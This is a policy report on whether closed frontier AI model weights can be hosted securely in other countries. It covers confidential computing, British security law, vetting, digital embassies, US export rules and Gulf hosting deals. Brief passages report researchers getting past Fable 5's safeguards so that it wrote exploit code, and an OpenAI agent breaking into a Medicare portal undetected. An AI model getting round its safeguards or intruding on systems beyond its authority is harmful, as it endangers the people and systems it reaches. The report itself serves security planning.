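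| Protection | Maturity at the end of 2026 | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU with a protected Intel or AMD processor | On sale | About 2% at best, by Nvidia's figures; much more if badly tuned |
| Accelerator that controls its own memory and checks the sequence of operations | Research prototype from 2024 | Generally under 0.1% on models of 7 to 13 billion parameters |
| Encrypted links between accelerators | On sale for up to eight Blackwell GPUs | No separate figure |
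| Tamper protection for the whole accelerator | A requirement in the SL5 draft | No figure |

The figure of 2 per cent comes from NVIDIA, which reports that protected inference on Blackwell reaches up to 98 per cent of normal speed. The 98 per cent is a best case. Phala, which sells confidential computing, reports a test on Blackwell in which protection made users wait 131 per cent longer for the first word of an answer. Changes to the serving software cut the increase to 2 per cent. Phala also made a 120-billion-parameter model load 34 times faster by reorganising how the system moved the weights. Both companies want to sell the technology, but both sets of results indicate that speed is no longer a good reason to avoid it, provided the host employs engineers who can tune it.

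Time is the greater obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether suitable accelerators will exist by their target of 2028 or 2029. The Ascend-CC prototype suggests that some of the work could be done sooner through new firmware for chips that already have the right components, but firmware can't add tamper protection. A host that fills a building with Blackwell chips in 2027 will probably have to replace them before it can protect model weights from itself.

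### Computing on encrypted data

A more radical approach would have the host run the model without ever decrypting its weights. Homomorphic encryption would allow this, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and get an encrypted answer. Attackers would have no protected area to break into and no signing key to steal.

Encrypted computing is too slow for this purpose. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it had not matured enough for AI inference at the necessary scale and speed, and Dhar and colleagues had called it impractical for their setting a year earlier. If encrypted computing took 1,000 times as long, for example, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours, or the host would need about 1,000 times as many chips.

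The host faces another difficulty besides speed. If the developer encrypts the weights with its own key, the answers are also encrypted with that key, and the developer has to help decrypt each one. The developer could therefore cut the host off at the next question, instead of having to wait for the next restart.

### Which hosts become acceptable?

Amazon, Google and Microsoft already sell confidential computing in their clouds, mostly to customers who want to protect their own data. The clearest commercial example of its use for closed weights on other people's premises is Google, which announced in 2025 that customers could run its Gemini models in their own data centres on Nvidia Blackwell machines with confidential computing. This suggests that a leading developer finds the protection good enough for customers it has chosen and bound by contract, but it doesn't show that the machines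 would withstand a customer who tried to break them. Anthropic helped to write the 2025 design, which sets out principles and risks but does not announce a service.

Protected chips are worth demanding now from a host in an allied country. They suit a site where the developer trusts the people with physical access to the machines but not everyone who might log in. The chips would be a real obstacle to a corrupt administrator, an intruder from the national network or anyone carrying out a court order to copy a server's memory remotely. The developer should still exclude chips with known flaws, keep control of the key server and retain the egress limit, because there were too many software attacks in 2026 to rely on the chips alone.

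A neutral host that owns and guards the building is acceptable for an older model whose theft would do limited harm. For a current model, the developer's own staff, or a company it trusts, would have to control the room and inspect the machines. The developer would then be relying on people again, with the chips as a second safeguard.

A state that is likely to steal the weights remains an unacceptable host for any model worth stealing. It can remove a server from the rack, work on it for as long as it likes, and pay for far better equipment than a university bought for under $1,000. That could change once accelerators protect themselves without help from the processor, resist physical tampering, and have survived several years of attacks by independent researchers. No chip on sale in December 2026 meets those conditions.

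## What must the host country do, and how can it prove it?

No chip on sale can keep weights secret from a determined owner of the building, so a developer still has to rely on the people and laws around the site. The operator can pay for shielded rooms, guards and a cap on outgoing data, but it can't supply everything a developer would want.

| Protection | Why the operator needs the state |
|---|---|
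| Secure carriers | The operator is only one customer of the phone and fibre companies |
| Removal of high-risk suppliers | Only a government can order every carrier to replace equipment |
| Staff vetting | Employers can't search intelligence files |
| Counter-intelligence | A company can't lawfully tap a foreign spy's phone |
| Prompt disclosure of breaches | Carriers and suppliers have commercial reasons to keep quiet |
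| Physical defence | A company can't run air defences |
| Limits on compelled access | Only the state can restrict its own powers |

Britain is a good country to test against this list. It is an American ally with capable agencies, and it openly wants the hosting business. The 2025 advisory on the carrier intrusions reported the same activity in Britain, so its networks are permeable too.

### Britain's "trusted location" programme

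In January 2026 Britain's science department, its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, and its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced a joint research programme on protecting weights and other sensitive data. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026), a call for information, gives one aim as making the country "a trusted location for frontier AI development and deployment". It lists eight areas that the programme may explore:

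- gateways that control what passes between networks of different trust levels
- evidence that a cluster is running approved hardware, software and weights
- cryptographic limits on copying weights
- confidential computing that outsiders can verify and that resists side channels
- advanced cryptography that exposes less of the data and the model
- monitoring of the fast links between chips for intruders and outgoing data
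- records of the whole system's activity, for finding and investigating a break-in
- defences against extracting a model through its answers

All eight concern the machines and the links between them. That fits the view that a well-built site can be secure even if the national network is not. British firms also have long experience of building such gateways for government. But the list leaves out carriers, staff vetting and the government's own legal powers, so even if the programme fully succeeded, a developer could still have most of the worries in the table.

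The call closed on 28 February and offered no money or contracts. The government planned to use the replies to choose technical pilots, with tests in a controlled environment, and said it might publish a short summary. Neither a summary nor a pilot result seems to have appeared by December. At least two organisations published their own replies: HackerOne, which sells security testing, and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes confidential computing. The Consortium's *Response to Call for Information* (2026) argues for moving beyond defences at a site's perimeter, which is in line with the group's purpose.

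### Carriers and Huawei

British law on carriers is further along than the research. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021, already in force, requires carriers to identify and reduce security risks and prepare for breaches. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can fine a carrier up to 10 per cent of its turnover. A code of practice phases in the detailed measures, with the last due in March 2028. Carriers must tell Ofcom about any breach that significantly affects their service or puts an intruder in a position to do so later. This covers the dormant intruders that worried American officials, provided the carrier knows they are there.

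The best-known British measure is the removal of equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese supplier. In October 2022 the government issued a legal direction requiring 35 operators to remove it from the core, the central systems that manage a network's traffic, by the end of 2023, and from 5G networks entirely by the end of 2027. For full-fibre lines, the direction only caps Huawei's share. A data centre connects by fibre, so the 5G deadline does more to secure its engineers' phones than the site's own lines.

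Removing Huawei equipment closes one route into a network, but it would not have stopped the intrusions into American carriers, where the intruders used known flaws and weak passwords in ordinary routers. The duty to find and fix such weaknesses therefore matters more to a developer than the Huawei ban. The ban is much easier to check, however, because an inspector can count the Huawei equipment that remains but has no comparable measure of a carrier's diligence.

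### Rules for data centres

Data centres have had less attention. The government designated them critical national infrastructure in September 2024, according to *Data centres*, a briefing for members of parliament by Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2026). That put them in the same category as water and energy, but the UK government's *Data centres*, a policy paper updated in March 2026, says they still have no minimum requirements for cyber security.

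The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would change this, but it was not yet law in early December. The Commons dealt with amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the bill up again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Even after the bill passes, ministers will need further legislation to bring the data centre rules into force.

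Operators would have to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures against risks to their systems. Ofcom could demand information, enter and inspect sites, interview staff, order interim security measures and impose fines. The rules would apply to data centres with at least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner runs the site only for its own needs.

A site built to hold a frontier model could fall below those thresholds. If a rack of AI chips draws 130 kilowatts, a building with seven racks stays under 1 megawatt, and a company's own building with 76 racks stays under 10 megawatts. Seven racks might be enough for a service like the one described earlier, for 100,000 officials. The Bill lets ministers adjust the scope, so they could add any site that holds a frontier model's weights, whatever its size.

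The Bill also exempts data centre services that handle secret or top secret data for the government. The isolated SL5 site that a defence ministry might want would probably be exempt. Stricter rules for classified systems would presumably apply there, but a developer would need to see those rules, and evidence that the site follows them, before relying on them.

A new law would depend on capable inspectors to enforce it. In an October 2026 speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, recalled that early laws protecting child workers in the 1800s achieved little until Parliament created a factory inspectorate, at first with four inspectors (Narayan, 2026). Ofcom knows telecoms well, but it would need people who can assess a weight enclave, and the developers it might inspect are competing to hire the same people.

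Singapore has moved faster. In October 2026 it passed a law under which about two-thirds of its 70 data centres will need licences, Lee (2026) reports in *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules*. The regulator can fine firms up to S$1 million or 10 per cent of their turnover in Singapore. The state can also stop an insecure site from opening by refusing it a licence.

### How fast would a developer hear of a breach?

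Under the British Bill, an operator would send a first report within 24 hours of learning of a serious incident and a fuller one within 72 hours, with copies to the NCSC. It would also report near misses and breaches that do not interrupt the service. Including such breaches is essential because a theft of weights might not interrupt the service. Business Quarter explains that operators would notify affected customers after sending the full report, so a developer that relied on the law alone might hear about an intruder three days after the operator did.

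Whether three days matters depends on whether the site caps outgoing data. Without a cap, a thief could copy the weights within hours. Under the cap of 25 kilobits per second worked out earlier, the thief would get about 0.8 gigabytes in 72 hours, less than 1 per cent of a copy compressed to 100 gigabytes. A developer should still write a shorter deadline into its contract, because making a phone call takes the host almost no effort.

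The longer delay comes before a breach is detected, when the reporting deadline hasn't yet started. Attackers were inside South Korea's largest mobile carrier for almost four years before it noticed. In *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026), Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks says mandatory reporting of AI incidents needs to go with monitoring that catches them as they happen. She gives the example of an OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal and went undetected and undisclosed for months. Her employer sells monitoring, but the long delays before detection support her point.

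Singapore publicly disclosed the intrusions into its four main carriers. A developer that marked Singapore down for this would be rewarding countries that find or disclose less. It makes more sense to count a prompt, detailed disclosure in a host's favour and to worry about a capable target that has never reported an intrusion.

### Vetting, counter-intelligence and guards

A private employer can check a technician's references and credit history, but it can't find out whether a foreign intelligence officer has been trying to recruit him. The SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, part of the draft standard described earlier, sets out two ways to vet people who enter a weight enclave without an escort. A formal partnership with the government would give the strongest assurance but may need new legal authority. Otherwise developers could run their own five-tier clearance system, which would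 work much better if the government shared information with them.

The private system would re-examine people every 18 months at the lowest tier and every 13 months at the highest. Under a government partnership, the government's timetable would apply. For Developed Vetting, Britain's highest routine clearance, formal reviews are normally seven years apart. A careful site operator would want both checks, because the state's is deeper and the company's is more frequent.

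A British site would also need a rule change or a workaround, because a British security clearance generally requires a sponsor whose government work calls for one. A guard at a private data centre serving hospitals might not qualify. The government could fix this by sponsoring everyone with access to a designated enclave.

The draft has no rule for vetting people who aren't American citizens. A British site could manage this gap, because Britain and the United States already accept each other's clearances for some defence work. A neutral host has no such arrangement, and its vetting files would be only as trustworthy as the agency that keeps them. The SL5 Task Force's *Open Questions* also does not settle whether privacy laws in California and Illinois let employers monitor staff closely enough. European privacy laws are strict too, so European hosts may have to pass new legislation before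 they can offer the monitoring that the standard assumes.

Vetting covers a person's past, so counter-intelligence has to detect what happens afterwards, such as an approach at a conference or a sudden payment. Britain's security service can watch foreign intelligence officers, warn a site that someone is targeting its staff, and start a prosecution. Under the National Security Act 2023, obtaining trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison. That threat deters a bribed engineer more than a foreign officer who will soon leave the country.

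For physical defence, it would make more sense for Britain to put the enclave inside a site that is already guarded, such as a military base, than to give it a dedicated armed police unit. Britain's civil nuclear sites have their own armed force, the Civil Nuclear Constabulary, but a building with seven racks of chips would hardly justify a unit of its own, and critical infrastructure status does not by itself bring armed guards to data centres. Using a guarded site would make the developer rely even more heavily on the host government, which would control entry to the site.

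### The government's own access

A host can do all of this well and still keep the legal power to take the weights or have someone else copy them. The Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets British ministers, with a judge's approval, order communications companies to maintain the technical means to help with surveillance, and it generally forbids the companies to disclose the order. In February 2025, after press reports that Britain had secretly told Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, Apple withdrew its strongest backup encryption from British customers. Nothing suggests that Britain has used these powers to obtain model weights, and it is unclear how far they would apply to an inference site. But a developer can't check for orders that the company receiving them is forbidden to disclose.

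Britain is also seeking new powers over AI companies. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government presents an amendment to the Bill on 19 October as a way to understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, a comment piece on what appears to be the same amendment, Smith (2026) reads it as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions could be right, because a power to investigate incidents can be broad. Inspecting a model is very different from copying its weights, but a government that wants to be a trusted location would still do well to write that distinction into the law.

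*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give AISI its new models to test. Muncaster reports that the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, and that AISI had resumed testing frontier models by mid-October. If the US government can interrupt a close ally's temporary access to a model, a British site holding the weights permanently would need US support as well as the developer's.

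The most useful promise a host could make is narrow. It could exempt model weights and the keys that protect them from compelled access, require any other order affecting the site to go to the developer as well as the host, and let the developer challenge that order in court. The government would give up little that it needs for ordinary investigations, because police could still obtain a particular user's records and don't need the weights to solve a case such as fraud.

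### Could a digital embassy hold a company's weights?

Some governments already promise not to interfere with foreign data they host. A digital embassy is a store of one state's data on another state's territory, with legal protection similar to that of a diplomatic mission. Under a 2017 treaty, Estonia keeps backup copies of important government records in Luxembourg so that they would survive an invasion or a major cyberattack. Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's consent.

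Newer versions rest on the host's domestic law. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026), written with the consultancy Bain, describes a law in Bahrain that lets foreign jurisdictions apply their own laws to designated cloud environments, with approval case by case. A draft Saudi law goes further and defines three kinds of hub:

| Saudi hub | Arrangement | Fit with a developer's weights |
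|---|---|---|
| Private | A dedicated site solely under the guest country's law | Strong protection, but built around a guest government |
| Extended | An operator or its users may run workloads under the guest country's law | The closest fit for a private developer |
| Virtual | Foreign workloads share facilities but stay under a foreign state's authority | Weak fit, because other tenants share the facilities |

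The idea could therefore cover a private company's weights, at least in principle. A treaty would be a sturdier basis than an ordinary law, because the host's parliament can repeal a law the following year, while breaking a treaty means a dispute with another government. But a company can't sign a treaty, so its own government would have to, and might ask for something in return, such as a say in who may use the model. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in February 2026 suggests that a developer might not want its own government as a custodian.

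Another difference is that Estonia's records in Luxembourg serve Estonians, while a frontier model on British soil would serve British hospitals, whose patients expect British law to protect their data. The agreement would have to give the weights and keys immunity but keep requests and answers under local law. Since all of these are in the same chips while the model runs, the lawyers would need engineers to tell them where immunity ends.

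Immunity would also hinder the protections described above. If British officials may not enter, Ofcom can't inspect the site and the police can't pursue a burglar inside. The treaty could include advance consent for emergencies and joint inspections, although each exception gives a dishonest host another pretext to enter. A promise of immunity would also undermine the case for holding weights locally as insurance against a foreign kill switch, because the host would have agreed not to touch them if the developer switched them off.

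A digital embassy's immunity can rule out secret but lawful orders from the host government, which are the main remaining worry about an allied host. For Britain, the narrower exemption for weights and keys would achieve most of that without a treaty. A treaty would be worth the trouble for a host whose courts a developer does not trust, but it would not prevent covert theft by the host's spies or anyone else's, because a spy willing to break in will ignore legal immunity. Legal protection does not stop drones either. Bahrain's cloud law was in force when Iranian strikes took Amazon's data centres there out of service.

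### Looking for an intruder nobody has seen

Laws are public, so a developer can check whether a host has passed them. It is much harder for the developer to establish that no hostile state has already penetrated the carriers or the site, but four kinds of evidence are available.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Self-certification by the operator | The operator knows the rules and accepts responsibility | Anyone the operator has not found, or would rather not report |
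| Outside audit | Controls exist and worked in the records the auditor sampled | An intruder outside the agreed scope, or one who alters the records |
| Government accreditation | People, premises and suppliers pass checks that draw on secret intelligence | An intruder unknown to the agencies, or one who works for them |
| Intrusion test by the developer or its government | A way in exists, or these testers did not find one | An intruder who is already inside and keeps quiet |

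A search that finds nothing is some evidence that a network is clean, and its strength depends on how likely the team was to find an intruder. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a hostile state is inside a carrier's network. If a team that would find such an intruder 60 per cent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to 0.12 / 0.82, or about 15 per cent. If the intruder is skilled enough that the team would find it only 10 per cent of the time, the chance falls only to 28 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why finding nothing gives reassurance about criminals but very little about the best intelligence services. A second search helps only if it uses different methods, because a team that repeats the first search will miss the same things.

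Self-certification adds the least proof. An official outside the project normally has to approve the construction of American government rooms that hold intelligence secrets. The SL5 draft accepts self-certification instead, despite the task force's own doubts. An operator's signed certification is useful mainly because a developer can sue if it is false.

An outside auditor has less reason to overstate the site's security, though the site usually pays for the audit. The greater problem is that the people who need the results may not get to read them, as when AT&T and Verizon withheld security assessments from a senator's staff. A host should therefore agree before the audit that the developer will receive the full report, including a list of the systems the auditor did not examine. The World Economic Forum suggests a standing joint commission that regularly reviews a digital embassy's system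 records, audit results and important changes. This is better than a yearly certificate because a network can be breached soon after an audit ends.

Government accreditation has a large advantage over an audit because intelligence agencies sometimes learn of an intrusion by spying on the intruder, which auditors cannot do. But IAPS notes that foreign states frequently breach even high-security government systems, so an agency's approval does not guarantee security. The host's agency may also have a conflict of interest, because it may want the investment or the weights. Accreditation by the developer's own government avoids that conflict but requires the host to open its networks to foreign officials. Britain and the United States could probably agree to this. Telecompaper reports that the Bill would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland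 and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes both countries. The list therefore includes the government of an American developer, but not that of a Japanese or Singaporean one.

Intrusion tests produce the strongest evidence when they succeed, because a tester who walks out with a dummy weight file has proved that the site can be breached. Failed attempts are much weaker evidence. If ten independent attempts all fail, testers can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the site would let in no more than about one attacker in four. To show with the same confidence that it stops all but one operation in 5,000, the standard required in the earlier break-even example, the site would have to defeat about 15,000 attempts in a row. Real attackers also do things that testers may not, such as blackmailing a guard or spending three years inside a supplier.

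The tests would have to include the carriers, which belong to other companies. Britain could build on TBEST, an Ofcom scheme in which testers imitate real attackers against telecoms companies. A host could invite the developer's testers to take part and let them see the results. Otherwise the developer would have to take Ofcom's word for the outcome, as it would with accreditation.

A better use of testers is to measure how well the host finds intruders. The developer's team could plant 20 harmless programs that imitate a slow, quiet intrusion in the site's systems and, with permission, in those of the carriers that serve it. If the defenders find 18 within a month, the developer can replace the 60 per cent guessed above with a measured rate of 90 per cent. If they find only three, a clean report from them is very weak evidence that the site has no intruders. The measured rate would still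 overstate how well the defenders can find the best foreign services, which use methods that the testers don't know.

Hosts can also publish measurements of how they find and fix flaws. Narayan said in October that a central monitoring service had cut the time the British government takes to fix known weaknesses in its systems from 50 days to eight. Separately, government teams used frontier models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector software, then patched them. Readers can't tell from either figure whether anyone got in during the 50 days. But the carrier intruders relied on known flaws, so repair time is one of the few public figures that bear directly on how easily intruders can get into a country's networks. Britain could require its carriers to report their repair times too.

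### Why a shared standard would help

At present a host would have to assemble this evidence separately for every developer, and each developer would judge it differently. IAPS wants a common standard partly so that companies can credibly show how secure they are, and the same reasoning applies to host countries.

A signal of security is credible when it is much harder for an insecure host to send than for a secure one. Any government can call itself a trusted location, so the claim is weak evidence. Passing a demanding inspection is stronger evidence, because an insecure site would have to become secure or risk an embarrassing failure. Insurance premiums would be another useful check, because if insurers charged much more to cover weights at one certified site than at another, a developer would have reason to ask them why.

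Such a standard would still cover only part of what a developer needs to know. Drafts so far cover sites and their staff, but none would certify a country's carriers or the restraint of its security services. Britain could supply the missing part itself by setting a public target for how quickly carriers find planted intruders and letting an allied government check the results.

The government can also offer operators quicker connections to the electricity grid in return. Clark and colleagues describe a voluntary Data Centre Covenant, published in October 2026, under which "strategic" data centres get help with this if they meet tests of local benefit, including environmental standards and investment in skills. Adding a security test for sites that hold frontier weights would cost the government little, and operators would have a strong reason to pass it in a country where a grid connection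 can take years.

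## On what terms have weights been allowed abroad?

Closed frontier models already run outside the United States, so developers have accepted some foreign hosts. The terms for hosting come partly from private contracts, most of which outsiders can't read, and partly from the American government. In 2025 the government published conditions for storing weights abroad, and in 2026 it briefly barred foreigners from using two models.

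### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the Biden administration's last week, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, issued a general rule on sending model weights abroad. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models to any other country, and it restricted the chips needed to train them.

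The control on weights covered models trained with at least 10^26 operations. By a common rule of thumb, the number of training operations is about six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model with a trillion weights would reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, a realistic amount for a frontier model.

The rule exempted open-weight models. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, notes that it also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, even if they were above the threshold. Each strong open release could therefore have exempted some closed models. The same reasoning applies to hosting older models at less secure sites.

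The control would still have applied to a controlled model after someone abroad quantized it to shrink the file or trained it further, according to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents. The text also directed cloud companies that helped a foreign customer train such a model to ask whether the customer meant to export it.

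The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that any export of an advanced model raised the risk of theft, even to an approved company in an allied country with strong export controls. But it also wrote that American developers might need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well, and it thought the United States could not keep its lead in AI if they were unable to do so. It therefore required a licence for these exports, with a large exception.

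The exception let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 listed allies keep controlled weights abroad without a licence, provided the building met certain security conditions. It did not apply in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, which include China. Microsoft, for example, could have stored OpenAI's weights at a suitable site in the UAE without a licence, while the Emirati AI company G42 would have needed one to hold the same weights in the same building.

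The security conditions were in paragraphs 14, 15 and 18 of Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the export regulations. The supplement set guidelines for foreign data centres seeking advance approval to receive American chips, but a site storing weights under the exception had to meet these conditions even without that approval. The test therefore applied to the facility, and a weak national network did not disqualify a country under the exception.

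Testing the building instead of the country was sensible, but where a company is headquartered is only a rough guide to who controls its machines. An American company may rent a data hall from a local landlord who employs the guards, and the exception would treat it the same as a company that owned the building.

### How the rule ended

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and until 15 January 2026 to meet the three paragraphs on storing weights. On 13 May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would rescind and replace the rule.

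The announcement was a press release, which left the rule's legal status in doubt. Pillsbury, a law firm, said companies had to judge for themselves the risk of not complying. The government then took a year and a half to resolve this. It sent a replacement rule for review on 26 February 2026 but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

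The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. The storage conditions therefore provide no evidence of which sites could pass, how long approval would take or whether the measures worked. A host can use them as an example of what one administration wanted, but no developer has to accept them as proof of security.

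### What governs weights now

The November rule removed the export category for model weights, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. No general US rule now sets a security standard for closed weights stored in an allied country. The US government can still require a licence for a particular model by writing to its developer, as it did in June 2026.

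Chip controls have more influence on ordinary hosting plans. The new rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because officials see a higher risk that someone there will divert them to China. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Singaporean host that wants to own its machines therefore needs American permission to get the chips, while an American cloud company building in Singapore may not. This makes a site run by an American company easier to build, although the rule doesn't mention where the weights should go.

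It also restricts what else a host may do with its chips. A data centre anywhere needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure the regulations use to compare chips. An Nvidia H100 chip scores a little under 16,000, so the limit is about 760 of them. Several data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading its Chinese customers among them. Sites that were already over the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence.

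The rule is meant to keep Chinese companies from training and running advanced models on American chips, not to secure weights, so a site could comply fully while leaving its management network open to intruders. But data centres will have to find out who owns their customers, which a developer worried about neighbouring tenants may welcome.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

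Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

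The letter gave no detailed reasons. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then found several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the comparison is a good argument against treating these abilities as unique to Fable 5.

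Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, according to a report summarised in the Executive Brief's *White House export curbs on Anthropic’s Mythos followed China-access fears, Semafor reports*. That would be closer to the fear that makes a developer refuse a host, but a group can gain access to a model without stealing its weights. Nothing in that account indicates that anyone copied the weights or that a foreign data centre was to blame.

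The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The letter allowing this, quoted by Tech Policy Press, also covered those institutions' foreign employees. It did not mention any change for Fable 5 (Fortune, 2026), so the model with more safeguards stayed unavailable for longer.

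On 30 June the government withdrew the remaining controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited a new evaluation of "diversion risks", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW, citing a letter seen by Reuters, reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It promised to give officials early access to important new models, share information about serious misuse, and provide computing power for government research.

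Most users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after losing it. None of the published terms for ending the order required Anthropic to move weights, secure a foreign site or leave a country.

### Access and storage are different legal questions

The Diffusion Rule covered where a company could keep a copy of the weights. The June order also covered who could use the model, even if the weights stayed in the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the order applied both to sending the model abroad and to "release of the model" to a foreign national. Under American export law, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country.

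The essay argues that answering a user's question probably doesn't count as a release. The user sees the answer but not the weights, architecture or source code, and the government has long treated cloud computing as a service outside the export regulations. Commerce could point to distillation, in which users extract a model's abilities through its answers, but that is a weak basis for treating every answer as an export of the model. Commerce's own rules don't treat sharing a finished program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from the program.

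The legal basis was also odd because Commerce cited a rule about military and intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. A company challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government withdrew it.

These doubts help remote users, who only send requests, more than hosts, who receive a copy of the weights. The essay's argument depends on users never receiving the weights, and the essay accepts that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology, so hosts are on weaker legal ground. Washington would not need the most disputed part of its June argument to stop a transfer of weights to a foreign data centre.

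A local copy might keep working after such an order, depending on who controls it. If Anthropic ran the foreign site, it would have had to switch off the model there too. If the host ran the site and held the keys, the model would have kept running unless the host shut it down. The letter was addressed to Anthropic, so it is unclear how far it would have bound a foreign company that already had the weights. But the wording Commerce used to lift the controls covered transfers within a foreign country as well as exports from America, which suggests that officials thought their authority extended beyond the border.

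The order gave governments a good reason to want control of a local copy. It also gave developers a new reason to be careful about providing one, since a developer that couldn't switch off the host's copy might be unable to comply with its own government's next order.

### Microsoft and G42

The Gulf has the best-known agreements for hosting American AI abroad. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The companies said the deal was backed by binding assurances to the American and Emirati governments about the secure use of AI. G42 had been removing Chinese equipment, including Huawei's, under American pressure.

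Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters in May 2024 that a later stage of the company's deal with G42 could involve sending model weights to the UAE. Microsoft was considering what it called a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted entry. Smith also said Microsoft could seek financial penalties against G42 through arbitration in London, which would keep a dispute out of the Emirati courts.

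These terms are sensible for a host that might be careless or break a contract. The vault is an early version of the weight enclave in later designs, and arbitration gives G42 a financial reason to keep its promises. Neither would do much about a theft that nobody detects, and Microsoft might have trouble proving which site stolen weights came from.

In November 2025, Smith wrote that Microsoft was using chips in the UAE to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers. By then, American licences had allowed Microsoft to bring in chips equivalent to about 82,000 of Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020. Chips need a model's weights to run it, so Smith's statement is strong public evidence that closed weights from leading developers have been in the country. He did not list the model versions.

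Microsoft operates the service but doesn't control everything around the machines. Khazna, a data centre company in the G42 group, is building some of the extra capacity. The full text of the assurances is not public, and it is not publicly known whether Microsoft built its vault. An outsider therefore can't tell what level of attacker the site could stop, or who may enter the rooms where the weights are in use.

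### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE, announced in May 2025, is a larger project. G42 is building the data centre in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. It is planned to have 1 gigawatt of computing capacity, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026, on a campus that could grow to 5 gigawatts. Nvidia, Cisco and the Japanese investor SoftBank are also partners.

The two governments added terms of their own. The Commerce Department said that American companies would operate the data centres on the wider campus, and the UAE agreed to bring its national security regulations closer to America's, with protections against diverting American technology. These promises go beyond what a site operator could offer alone, but they deal mainly with chips and unauthorised customers. The published summaries contain no measure of how secure Emirati carriers are.

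The partners have not published which models the site will hold, whether any will be unreleased, or which security level the builders are aiming for. They also have not said who could erase the weights in an emergency. Iran's strikes on Amazon sites in the region made that question more urgent.

A 1-gigawatt site could train models as well as run them, which would give the host government far more leverage than a small inference site. The reported arrangement, in which an Emirati company builds the site and American companies operate it, protects the weights only if the operators also control entry, maintenance and the management network.

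### Quieter arrangements in Asia and Europe

Much foreign hosting involves no special treaty or named campus. Amazon's cloud customers can keep their requests to some of Anthropic's Claude models within Japan or within Australia. Amazon needs a copy of the weights in a country to answer requests there, so this option implies that Claude's weights are in both countries. Amazon operates the machines under its ordinary cloud terms and does not publish where each copy is or how it protects that copy against a hostile state.

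The 2025 official advisory on carrier intrusions listed Australia among the countries where investigators had seen such activity, yet an American developer's weights were available through a cloud service there. Known intrusions into a country's networks therefore don't automatically rule out hosting, at least when the country is an ally and a familiar American company runs the site. This doesn't prove that the site is secure, since a theft could have gone undetected and the developer may have accepted the risk for commercial reasons.

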